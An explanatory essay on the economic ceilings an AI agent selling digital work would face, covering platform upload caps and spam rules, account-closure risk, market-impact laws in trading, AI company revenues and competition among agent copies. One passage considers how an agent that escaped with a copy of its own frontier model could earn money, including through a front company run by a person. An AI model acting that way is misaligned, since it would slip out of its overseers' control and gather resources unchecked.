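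Rival sellers would save on programming too, and could spend the money on ads. AI also makes ads cheaper to produce, which Madison & Wall says lets companies put more of their marketing budgets into buying ad space. In the auction described earlier, a new advertiser bidding $9 would raise the price the top bidder pays from $8 to $9. If thousands of sellers used AI to build similar apps and advertised them, they would bid up one another's cost of getting customers, and much of what they had saved on programming would go to the companies that sell the ads.

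## How do platforms limit what one seller can offer?

A seller on Amazon or the App Store needs the platform's permission to reach buyers. Several platforms have tightened their rules since AI made it easy to produce books, songs and apps in bulk. Many of the new rules restrict volume rather than the use of AI.

### Why a platform turns sellers away

A platform usually takes a share of what buyers spend, so a listing that mostly draws sales from other listings can earn its seller money while bringing the platform almost nothing. Suppose a new budgeting app would sell $50 of subscriptions, and $45 of that would otherwise have gone to other apps in the same store. If the store charges a 30 percent fee, the seller receives $35, while the store collects only $1.50 more than before. Paying a reviewer to check the app for ten minutes would cost the store more than that.

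Bad listings also make good ones harder to find, and buyers who keep seeing bad ones may stop looking. Fraud costs money directly. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* puts the fraudulent transactions the company prevented that year at $2.2 billion.

Platforms reject many of the products that sellers submit. Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 1.2 million new apps and roughly 800,000 updates, according to SecurityWeek. That is about 22 percent, although developers can fix a rejected app and resubmit it. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the e-book seller Rakuten Kobo rejects 45 percent of the titles people try to upload. Michael Tamblyn, who runs Kobo, said these rejections give the staff more time for human authors.

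### One account for each seller

Amazon's *Kindle Direct Publishing Terms and Conditions* (2024) allow a publisher only one account at a time. Amazon can check the publisher's identity before opening an account or paying royalties, and again whenever the publisher changes the account details. The account holder must be an adult or a company that can sign a binding contract. An AI agent can't meet that condition, so a person or company has to hold the account for it.

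This rule limits the number of accounts to the number of people and companies willing to lend their names, however many agent copies are running. One account can still publish under many pen names, so a seller can build several brands.

Apple also excludes many sellers. In 2025, it rejected more than 138,000 applications to become a developer and closed 193,000 existing accounts over fraud concerns, according to Apple (2026).

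### Caps on publishing

In 2023, Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon had cut the limit on new titles to three a day for each user of Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. Amazon said it hadn't yet seen a spike in publishing but wanted to protect against abuse. Holloway recounts that Amazon has lowered the limit twice since.

| Limit took effect | New e-books allowed | Most in a year |
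|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 a day | 1,095 |
| 2025 | 10 a week | 520 |
| 21 September 2026 | 2 a week | 104 |

The current limit applies to each format separately, so an author can release the same two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardbacks in one week. It doesn't affect books already on sale.

Under a hard cap like this, a seller can't earn more by adding products beyond a fixed number. Coral Hart's 200 romance novels would have grossed about $1,000 each at $4 a copy. At that rate, a year of publishing at the cap would gross $104,000 from new books, and grossing a billion dollars in a year would take about 9,600 accounts. The cap only restricts sellers who rely on quantity, so it makes no difference to the author who grossed $1.7 million from eight titles.

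Amazon hasn't made its AI rule stricter. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared archived copies of the company's content guidelines and found the same AI section throughout. Amazon also invites publishers who regularly create many titles to ask for an exception to the cap, according to its *Create a Book* help page.

### Near-copies and unpopular work

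Apple rewrote its spam rule in June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple now tells developers not to submit apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available". In crowded categories such as flashlights, wallpaper and simple timers, it may also remove existing apps that developers don't update or that attract no customers. Developers who repeatedly submit low-effort apps can lose their accounts.

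Signs of spam include shared source code, repackaged templates and similar apps spread over several accounts. An agent that produced hundreds of variations on one program would fit that description closely.

The threat of removal also makes a large catalogue more expensive to maintain. Suppose a simple timer app earns $60 a year, and keeping it up to date takes $40 of compute. A seller with 1,000 such apps makes $20,000 a year instead of $60,000. Any app that earns less than $40 a year isn't worth updating, and the platform may remove an app that nobody uses even if the seller updates it.

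YouTube made a similar change in July 2025, when it clarified that channels can't earn advertising money from mass-produced or repetitive videos. A new channel also has to build an audience before it can share in that money. The usual threshold has been 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. At a third of a cent per stream, a track just below the minimum loses only about $3. But a seller with a million tracks at 900 streams each would lose about $3 million, its entire income from recordings. Spotify also removes tracks, and said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year.

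### Fees and paid bids

Freelance platforms could receive too many proposals if applying were free. Upwork charges freelancers for most applications through tokens called Connects, which have cost 15 cents each. A proposal that takes 16 Connects costs $2.40, so a freelancer who wins one job in ten spends $24 on proposals for each contract. An agent that applies for everything and wins one job in 50 spends $120, more than many small jobs are worth. The cost of winning each job rises as the agent applies for work that suits it less well, even though the price of a bid stays the same.

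A percentage fee, by contrast, lowers the seller's income at every level of output but barely changes which level is most profitable. In the invented spreadsheet niche, where each job costs $10 in compute, the seller made the most profit, $2.025 million a year, at 45,000 jobs. With a 20 percent fee, each extra job must add $12.50 of revenue to cover its compute, because the seller keeps only $10 of that. The most profitable output drops slightly, to 43,750 jobs, while profit falls by about a quarter, to $1.53 million.

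### The queue at the App Store

In autumn 2026, several small and mid-sized game studios complained that Apple was taking weeks to approve some of their apps. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) attributes the delays to a flood of AI-made apps. The studios had seen no similar slowdown at Google Play.

Apple said it had processed an average of 378,000 app submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. That is roughly double the 2025 rate, which works out at about 175,000 a week. Apple has responded by automating more of the process, reviewing updates to existing apps first, and making it harder to resubmit an app without fixing its problems.

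Apple says the average review still took only 1.5 days, but some reviews could have taken much longer. If 95 percent of submissions took one day and the rest took 11, the average would be 1.5 days, yet nearly 19,000 submissions a week would take 11 days. New apps are more likely to face long waits, since Apple says some of them need extra scrutiny.

A queue delays income but doesn't cap it. A three-week wait is a nuisance to a studio that spends a year on a game, but it could take up most of an agent's time if the agent builds an app in a day and wants to learn from its first users before building the next.

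### When growth puts the whole account at risk

If Amazon closes a publisher's account for breaking its content rules, the publisher forfeits all unpaid royalties and is not allowed to open another account. Amazon pays royalties about 60 days after the end of the month in which a book sells, so the publisher usually stands to lose two to three months of income, along with all future sales on the platform.

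In 2025, 10,127 developers appealed after Apple closed their accounts, and Apple restored only 499 of those accounts, or about 5 percent. Many of the other developers may have been real fraudsters.

Suppose an agent can build up to 1,000 apps, each earning $500 a year, and publishes them all through one account. The apps don't compete with each other. The chance that the platform closes the account in a given year is

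p = 0.02 + 0.8 × (n/1,000)²

where n is the number of apps. A small account faces a risk of about 2 percent, and one at full capacity faces 82 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, a closure wipes out that year's income and the seller can never return.

The seller's expected income in the first year is 500n × (1 − p). Expected income in each later year is (1 − p) times the previous year's, so the expected total over the life of the account is 500n × (1 − p)/p.

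| Apps | Yearly risk of closure | Income if the account survives | Expected income, first year | Expected income, life of account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8% | $50,000 | $48,600 | $1.74 million |
| 150 | 3.8% | $75,000 | $72,150 | $1.90 million |
| 250 | 7.0% | $125,000 | $116,250 | $1.66 million |
| 500 | 22.0% | $250,000 | $195,000 | $0.89 million |
| 640 | 34.8% | $320,000 | $208,700 | $0.60 million |
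| 1,000 | 82.0% | $500,000 | $90,000 | $0.11 million |

A seller that cares only about this year's income should stop at about 640 apps, but one that plans to keep selling for years should stop at about 150, because each extra app puts many future years of income at risk. Running more copies of the agent wouldn't help, since they would all depend on the same account.

Platforms don't publish how the risk of closure changes with a seller's size. If closures depend only on the quality of the apps, a careful seller could use its full capacity. But a large catalogue can disappear very quickly. In *Apple Removed Every App My Software Company Has Ever Shipped*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes receiving 66 identical removal notices under the spam rule, one for every app the company had on the store. The developer says the apps had different purposes and designs, and that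 Apple didn't explain which other apps they resembled. The post gives only the developer's side of the dispute.

### Eight million dollars from fake streams

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, uploaded AI-generated songs to streaming services and used automated accounts to play them. He made $8 million this way between 2017 and 2024, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). The services divide a payout pool by share of listening, so the money came from other musicians.

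Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted close to four years. Smith also agreed to return the $8 million, so he lost the business's past income as well as its future income.

Fortune (2024) reported that the indictment put the royalties at about $1.2 million a year. Smith boasted in an email of a larger total, $12 million from more than four billion streams. Even at the height of the fraud, earning a billion dollars a year would have taken more than 800 operations of the same size, all drawing on the same few royalty pools.

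### Uneven enforcement, and the option to leave

Enforcement can also be slow, as it was in Smith's case. A music distributor flagged the streams as abuse in March 2018, but the payments continued for six more years, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people who fake streams see little legal risk. Cooke describes Smith's conviction as the first of its kind in the United States.

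Platforms sometimes act against honest sellers too. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes authors who lost their accounts and received either no reason or one too vague to understand. One studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had flagged its games as copies because of generic gameplay or visual style. If closures are partly random, a seller can't avoid them just by following the rules, and a large business on one platform is riskier than a seller would expect from the rules.

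Platforms also have reasons not to be too strict with sellers. They earn fees on whatever sells, including AI-generated work, and Upwork also earns money from unsuccessful bids. A platform that rejected every seller it had doubts about would lose some good ones to its rivals.

A seller who dislikes a platform's rules can sell elsewhere. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* point developers who don't want to follow them to the open web, and in the European Union developers can also distribute iPhone apps from their own websites. Authors have a harder choice, because Amazon includes self-published e-books in its Kindle subscription only if the author sells them nowhere else in digital form. In *From KU To Wide*, Lefebvre (2026) writes that some authors want to leave after seeing a peer's account suspended, but that most of them won't immediately replace the lost income by selling through other shops.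 The article appears on the blog of Draft2Digital, which distributes books to those other shops and so has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

A seller that uses its own website avoids the platform's fee but has to find its own customers. The median advertiser in the Facebook and Instagram experiments paid $38.16 for each extra customer, which equals a 30 percent store fee on about $127 of spending. If the seller has to win every customer through ads at that price, leaving the store saves money only if customers spend more than that each. Most small apps earn far less from a customer.

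## Which markets are large enough to pay one seller billions?

Financial markets are a good place to look for an exception to the low income ceilings in freelance work and app stores. A share of Apple is the same whoever sells it, so a trader needs no reputation or advertising, and the exchange finds a buyer almost instantly. Financial markets are also very deep, and researchers have measured their depth far more precisely than anyone has measured demand for novels or apps.

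### How a large order moves the price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. Someone who wants shares immediately takes the cheapest offer first and then works up the list. If sellers are offering 1,000 shares at $50.01, 2,000 at $50.02 and 3,000 at $50.04, a buyer of 6,000 shares pays just under $50.03 on average and uses up all three offers, so the next buyer has to pay more.

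The offers in the order book at any moment are usually a small part of a day's trading, so large investors split their orders into small pieces spread over hours or days. The price still tends to move against them, because other traders notice the buying and wonder what the buyer knows.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, turned this suspicion into a model. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price, but they see only the total of everyone's orders, so they can't tell whether a burst of buying comes from the insider or from noise traders. They respond by raising the price in proportion to the total:

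p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, x is the insider's order and u is the noise traders' order. Market depth is 1/λ, the number of shares that moves the price by a dollar. If the share is really worth v, the insider expects to make (v − p₀ − λx) on each of x shares. The most profitable order is (v − p₀)/2λ, and it earns (v − p₀)²/4λ.

Suppose a share trades at $100, the insider knows it is worth $102, and each 100,000 shares bought raises the price by a dollar. The insider makes the most, $100,000, by buying 100,000 shares at an expected price of $101. Buying 200,000 would push the price to $102 and leave no profit. Like the only seller in the spreadsheet niche, the insider stops halfway because a larger order worsens the price of every share in it.

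In Kyle's model, doubling the amount of noise trading makes the market twice as deep and doubles the insider's profit, because the insider can hide a larger order among the noise trades. Market makers break even on average, so the insider's gains are the noise traders' losses, and even a perfectly informed trader can't take more from a market than the other traders are willing to lose there.

### The square-root law

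In Kyle's model, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. In real markets, it moves the price only about twice as far. Traders and physicists call this the square-root law:

price impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the order, V is the normal daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility (roughly, how far the price moves on a typical day), and Y is a constant close to one.

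The most thorough test is in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024). The Tokyo Stock Exchange gave the researchers eight years of records that linked every order to an account, so they could work out which small trades belonged to one large order. They then estimated the exponent, which should be 0.5 if the law holds, for every frequently traded stock. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. They also simulated markets in which the law held exactly and got the same average and nearly the same spread, so the small gap from 0.5 probably comes from their estimation method. Estimates for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493.

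*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) also found the square-root pattern, over a 10,000-fold range of order sizes, after grouping ordinary trades in European index futures into about three million artificial orders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found it in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged together, and the exponent could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66, but that range still rules out a straight line, which would have an exponent of 1.

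Researchers disagree about what causes the square-root law. In Kyle's model, the price moves because an order might carry information. But artificial orders, which carry no one's private information, also follow the law. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) argues that the cause is mechanical: each small trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, and the effect then fades. The trader's cost is the same under either explanation.

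### The most profitable order

Let a stock have a daily volatility of 2 percent and a daily volume of $100 million, and let Y be 1. A trader has found a stock that is 0.5 percent too cheap, which is the trader's edge. Because the trader buys gradually while the price climbs, the average cost is about two thirds of the final price impact. Profit is then

Q × (edge − ⅔ × Y × σ × √(Q/V))

| Order | Final price impact | Average cost | Profit |
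|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $3,667 |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | 0.33% | $10,417 |
| $12.5 million | 0.71% | 0.47% | $3,574 |
| $25 million | 1.00% | 0.67% | −$41,667 |

The trader should keep buying until the price has risen by the full 0.5 percent, which happens at $6.25 million. Kyle's insider stopped halfway because every share in the order had the same price. This trader has already bought the earlier shares at lower prices, so only the price of the next share matters.

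At $10,417 a trade, earning a billion dollars a year takes 96,000 trades, or about 384 every trading day. It would take far fewer in a stock with $10 billion of daily volume, where the same edge earns about $1 million a trade. But a 0.5 percent pricing error is probably much harder to find in a stock that so many people watch.

If a better forecast doubles the edge to 1 percent, the most profitable order becomes four times as large and earns twice as much per dollar, so the total profit rises eightfold, to $83,333. This is a strong reason to expect a very capable AI to earn a great deal from trading. But if rivals find the same opportunity and halve the edge, the profit falls by seven eighths.

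The value of Y strongly affects these profits. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across individual traders, while Vasaikar gives 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for the guesswork. The maximum profit is about $4,600 if Y is 1.5 and $90,000 if Y is 0.34. Earning $90,000 would require buying more than half of a normal day's volume, which is probably too much for the law to hold. The calculation also leaves out commissions and the cost of selling the shares.

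Price impact hardly matters for a small trader. An agent with $10,000 would make about $49 from this opportunity and lose just over a dollar to impact. It would need more capital and a steady supply of mispriced stocks long before it needed a deeper market.

### Funds that turn money away

Hedge funds know their own trading costs, so the sizes they choose are some evidence of how much money their strategies can handle. The Medallion fund, which the mathematician Jim Simons built at Renaissance Technologies, is probably the most successful trading operation ever. According to Fortune (2024), Simons believed its algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. He closed it to new money in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and held it to around $10 billion by paying out the profits every year.

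*The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) puts the Medallion fund's returns at 75 to 80 percent a year before fees since 2010, and about 40 percent a year after fees over its whole life. The fund is private, so these numbers are hard to check. If they are right, $10 billion in the fund earned $7.5 billion to $8 billion a year before fees. That would mean one trading operation can earn several billion dollars a year, although it does so across stock, bond and commodity markets rather than in a single market.

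The payouts are also good evidence of a ceiling. If the fund could keep reinvesting its profits at 40 percent a year, $10 billion would grow to about $290 billion in ten years. Investors who expected that would be unlikely to take their money out every year.

Citadel, a much larger firm that manages about $78 billion, does something similar. *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026) reports that the firm will return about half of its investors' profits for the year, having already returned roughly $33 billion between 2017 and 2025. D.E. Shaw and Point72 have also returned billions.

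Other funds still want to grow. Millennium sought another $20 billion and received commitments of more than $30 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium's $20bn capital raise attracts more than $30bn of investor demand*. A manager who charges fees on assets may want to grow even after returns start to fall, so this doesn't prove that Millennium can invest the money without lowering its returns. But trading as a whole can absorb much more money than any one strategy. An AI could raise the limit on its trading income by finding new strategies instead of just putting more money into old ones.

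### The companies that sell AI and computing

Few markets have grown as fast as the AI market. AI companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* reports that it later passed $65 billion. A company growing this quickly earns much less over a full year than its run rate at the end of that year. Quartz (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $10 billion, which must be far too high if the run rate climbed from $1 billion to $9 billion that year. Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 alone, Fortune (2026)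 reported.

OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion. That is $20 billion less than earlier reports suggested, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Annualized revenue didn't grow between September and the end of November, and quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months of flat revenue don't establish a ceiling, but they show that a seller's income can stall even in a market this large.

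Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, is larger still. It took in $115.8 billion and made $65.3 billion in profit in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

| Seller | Revenue a year at the latest rate | $1 billion as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $463 billion | 0.2% |
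| Anthropic | Over $65 billion | Under 1.6% |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | 2% |
| All freelancers on Upwork | $3.7 billion | 27% |

Nvidia takes in a billion dollars about every 19 hours. The figures for Nvidia and the AI companies overlap, because AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing and some of that money goes to Nvidia. The figures also cover many products and kinds of customer. Even so, they make it hard to argue that digital markets are too small to support a billion-dollar seller.

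In one sense, copies of an AI already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, because much of what Anthropic's customers pay for is work done by copies of its AI model, Claude. But the money goes to Anthropic, which has several things that an agent starting out alone does not.

### What a newcomer lacks

Large customers sign contracts and want a supplier they can sue. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and other institutions, and over 1,000 corporate clients each spend more than $1 million a year. Those clients bring in at least a billion dollars a year. A seller on Upwork would need about 185,000 average clients to reach the same total. An anonymous seller might win thousands of small orders, but a bank is very unlikely to send it confidential documents or build a product on its service.

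Even an established company can lose customers over its legal position. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company said this could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, according to Fortune. An agent with no legal identity couldn't fight such a decision in court, as Anthropic could, and a government could probably cut it off from banks and cloud providers much more easily than it could an established company.

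These companies also need billions in capital. Futurum Group reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A newcomer can rent a few servers, but suppliers would not reserve a large part of next year's chip production for a buyer they had never heard of.

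Model quality also matters. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, finds that the most expensive models cost about a hundred times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the cheapest. It also explains that cheap models leave little room for profit because the cost of running a trained model depends mainly on chips, memory and energy. Anyone can download an open model and rent the same chips, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of running it, as it does in freelance work.

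An agent that escaped with a copy of its own frontier model would have a better product to sell, but it would still need somewhere to run the model and customers willing to buy from an unknown seller. It could avoid many of these problems by working through a real company, with a person who signs contracts and opens accounts. The company would face the usual risks of competition and bad luck, but it could legally enter deep markets.

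### Does cheaper work create more demand?

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became so cheap that people found many more uses for it. If AI has the same effect, adding more AI workers would enlarge the market for their work.

A price cut raises total spending when the price elasticity of demand is above one. If the price of a job halves and elasticity is 1.5, buyers want 2.8 times as many jobs and spend 41 percent more in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they want 41 percent more jobs but spend 29 percent less. For a Jevons effect, use has to grow by enough to outweigh the lower price. An increase in use alone doesn't show one, because people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper.

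*State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It found that demand is inelastic overall. Companies kept paying for expensive models in important work, while hobbyists moved to cheap ones. There was some evidence of a Jevons effect in very cheap and fast models, which people used for far more tasks. However, that evidence is a rise in tokens, and spending can fall even when token use rises. Some models priced near zero got little use because they weren't reliable enough or didn't suit any particular job.

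A serious weakness of comparing models in this way is that expensive models are usually better, so their heavy use may be due to quality and be poor evidence of how customers would respond to a price cut. A better test would change the price of one model for a random group of customers and measure their spending over several months. AI companies could easily run this experiment and may already have done so privately.

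Demand could also respond less to price as the market matures and companies that have built AI into their products account for more of it. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that independent developers are very sensitive to price, chatbot users are moderately sensitive, and these companies are much less so. The paper doesn't measure these differences.

Falling prices explain only part of the growth of Anthropic and Nvidia, though it looks like a powerful Jevons effect. Models also became able to do work they couldn't do two years earlier. Better products can enlarge a market even when demand responds weakly to price. An AI seller could benefit from either falling prices or better products, but the second requires it to keep improving.

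Evidence from software is less encouraging, because total use of new apps stayed roughly flat even as coding became much cheaper. The largest gains may be inside companies, where people now write small programs that no one would have paid a developer to make. These programs may be very valuable to the companies without earning anything for an outside seller.

### When the price of work falls to the cost of compute

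A seller in one niche can run out of buyers, but an economy full of AI workers would produce much more income to spend. Karnofsky's scenario relies on this growth. Two economic models describe how it might happen, and in both, the price of work falls toward the cost of the machines that can do it.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a collection of tasks that need different amounts of computing. Machines learn the simpler tasks first. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. This keeps wages high as long as some essential tasks still require people.

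Automation lowers wages by pushing people into the remaining human tasks, but new machines raise wages by making those tasks scarcer by comparison. If tasks are automated faster than machines are built, some people will do tasks that machines can also do. From then on, a unit of labour earns only as much as the machine that could replace it.

Wages can reach the floor well before machines can do everything. This happens once the automated share of tasks exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the stock of machines and L is the supply of labour in comparable units. With the simulations' starting values of K = 4.6 and L = 1, and no new machines, the threshold is 82 percent.

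When the simulated economy automates all work over 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, and output later grows by 18 percent a year. With full automation in five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, where a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year. These results assume that the economy can keep building machines. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops.

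Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for the distant future. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, the economy grows as fast as its stock of computing power. The wage for a job that AI also does becomes

W = A × α

where α is the computing power needed to do the job and A is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. People can still earn good wages if computing power is scarce, because each worker frees some of it for other uses. But labour's share of total income falls toward zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

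How quickly prices fall depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects a gradual adjustment, because running an AI remains expensive for some time. If good algorithms are scarce, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that protected it. The first seller with that ability could charge close to the old price for a while, as long as rivals lacked it.

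Both models assume competitive markets, so we can't use them to estimate how much a seller with a unique AI model would earn. They do support the idea that demand across a whole economy can keep up with a huge increase in supply, but sellers in a larger market don't necessarily make more profit.

If people do a million jobs a year for $50 each, an AI agent that learns to do them for $10 of rented compute can charge just under $50 and keep almost $40 million a year while it has no AI rivals. Once everyone has an equally good model, competition pushes the price down to $10. If elasticity is 1.5, buyers now want 11.2 million jobs and spend $112 million, more than twice what they spent before. All of that money pays for compute, so the sellers make no profit.

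The agent could buy the computers itself and collect that money as their owner, but it would need billions of dollars before it could earn a billion a year this way. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns until enough has been invested, and then the same return as other capital. At a 10 percent return, earning $1 billion a year would require $10 billion of hardware. In their simulations of full automation, capital earns about 40 percent after depreciation, which would cut the requirement to $2.5 billion.

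## Do many copies of an AI agent multiply its income?

With enough rented servers, an owner can go from one copy of an AI agent to a thousand overnight. For income to grow a thousandfold, the copies have to finish a thousand times as much work, buyers have to want all of it at close to the old price, and the extra revenue has to exceed the cost of the extra computing.

When an owner starts one more agent copy, yearly profit changes by

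extra jobs completed × marginal revenue per job − compute cost of the copy

The owner should keep adding copies until the marginal revenue from one more copy equals its compute cost. In the invented spreadsheet niche, the price of a job is 100 − q/1,000 dollars, where q is the number of jobs sold per year. Each job costs $10 in compute, and a copy does 1,000 jobs a year. The owner should therefore stop at 45 copies, which earn the maximum profit of $2.025 million a year, even with enough servers to run a million copies.

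At first, income grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. One copy earns $89,000 a year after compute costs, and ten earn $800,000, or nine times as much. But 45 copies earn only about 23 times as much as one.

### More copies usually get more work done

If copies do separate jobs, their total output should grow roughly in proportion to their number. A copy tidying one firm's spreadsheet doesn't need to coordinate with a copy working for another firm, so the main limit is how much computing the owner can pay for.

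Most research looks at a harder case, in which several agents share one task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent.

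Teams also amplified errors, by the researchers' measure by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without checking one another and 4.4 when a coordinator reviewed their work. Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. As single agents keep improving, more kinds of work should pass that threshold, although the statistical model behind the threshold explains only 37 percent of the variation in results.

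Kim and colleagues gave every set-up the same total computing budget, so they tested whether it helps to divide a fixed budget among several agents. An owner who adds copies, however, normally pays for more computing too.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to that situation, because it studies teams made of copies of one model. Performance rose and then fell as the team grew. Token use grew with the square of team size, as we would expect if every agent read every other agent's messages. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, was about 27 percent lower with eight agents than with one.

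Other studies found similar limits. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models finished more tasks in total but coordinated less well when the team doubled from 10 agents to 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, and o3-mini's from 95.4 to 46.8 percent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports early gains followed by diminishing returns, and proposes a fixed team structure that limits which agents have to communicate with each other. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

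*Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) reports the most optimistic result, with almost proportional growth up to 500 agents and coordination taking less than a tenth of the computing time. But the success rate fell from 95 percent with 10 agents to 86 percent with 500, and performance worsened quickly beyond 500.

Suppose each copy in the spreadsheet niche loses half a percent of its time for every other copy it has to keep in touch with. The best team then has 53 copies instead of 45, does only 39,220 jobs, and earns $1.85 million, 8 percent less than before. Past 101 copies, each new one would reduce the total number of jobs done. Coordination lowers this owner's income, but the shortage of buyers limits it much more.

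Some work also has to wait for people, as it did when human review held back software releases, and more copies would only add to the work waiting for them.

### What happens when copies compete with each other

The owner of the spreadsheet agents can hold their total output at 45,000 jobs. In a different case, nine copies each keep their own earnings and try to earn as much as possible. Each can rent unlimited computing, so the limit of 1,000 jobs per copy no longer applies.

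If one copy does x jobs and the other eight do y jobs between them, its profit is

x × (90 − (x + y)/1,000)

The 90 is the highest price anyone would pay, $100, minus the $10 cost of a job. The copy's profit stops rising when

90 − (2x + y)/1,000 = 0

The copies are identical, so they all do the same number of jobs and y equals 8x. That gives 10x = 90,000, or 9,000 jobs each. Together they sell 81,000 jobs at $19. After compute costs, each job earns $9, so each copy earns $81,000 and the nine together earn $729,000, or 36 percent of what a single owner could make.

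This is the Cournot model again. Each copy considers how one more job would lower the price of its own 9,000 jobs, but ignores the same drop in price on the other copies' 72,000. With N competing copies, each does 90,000/(N + 1) jobs.

| Competing copies | Jobs by each | Total jobs | Price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 45,000 | $55 | $2,025,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 60,000 | $40 | $1,800,000 |
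| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | $25 | $1,125,000 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 81,000 | $19 | $729,000 |
| 89 | 1,000 | 89,000 | $11 | $89,000 |

Together, the 89 copies in the last row earn no more than one copy would earn by doing 1,000 jobs as the only seller in the niche.

The nine copies could earn more by agreeing to do only 5,000 jobs each. The price would return to $55, and each copy would earn $225,000. But if one copy broke the agreement and did 25,000 jobs, the price would fall to $35. That copy would earn $625,000, while each of the others would earn only $125,000. A copy that cares only about its own income would have a reason to cheat, because it would gain $400,000. Someone who owned all nine copies wouldn't want it to, because the other eight would lose a total of $800,000.

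Coordination can therefore recover the $1.3 million that the copies lose by competing. It can't raise the total above $2.025 million, because it only returns the copies to the output that a sole seller would have chosen, and the buyers and the most they will pay haven't changed.

Coordinating the copies can fail to raise the owner's income, or even lower it, when sellers with other owners share the niche. If the owner's nine copies face nine outside sellers and start acting as one seller, they sell less and the outsiders sell more in response. In the Cournot model, the owner then earns about $67,000, compared with $202,000 if the copies had kept competing. Selling less raises the owner's income only when the owner controls most of the sellers in the niche.

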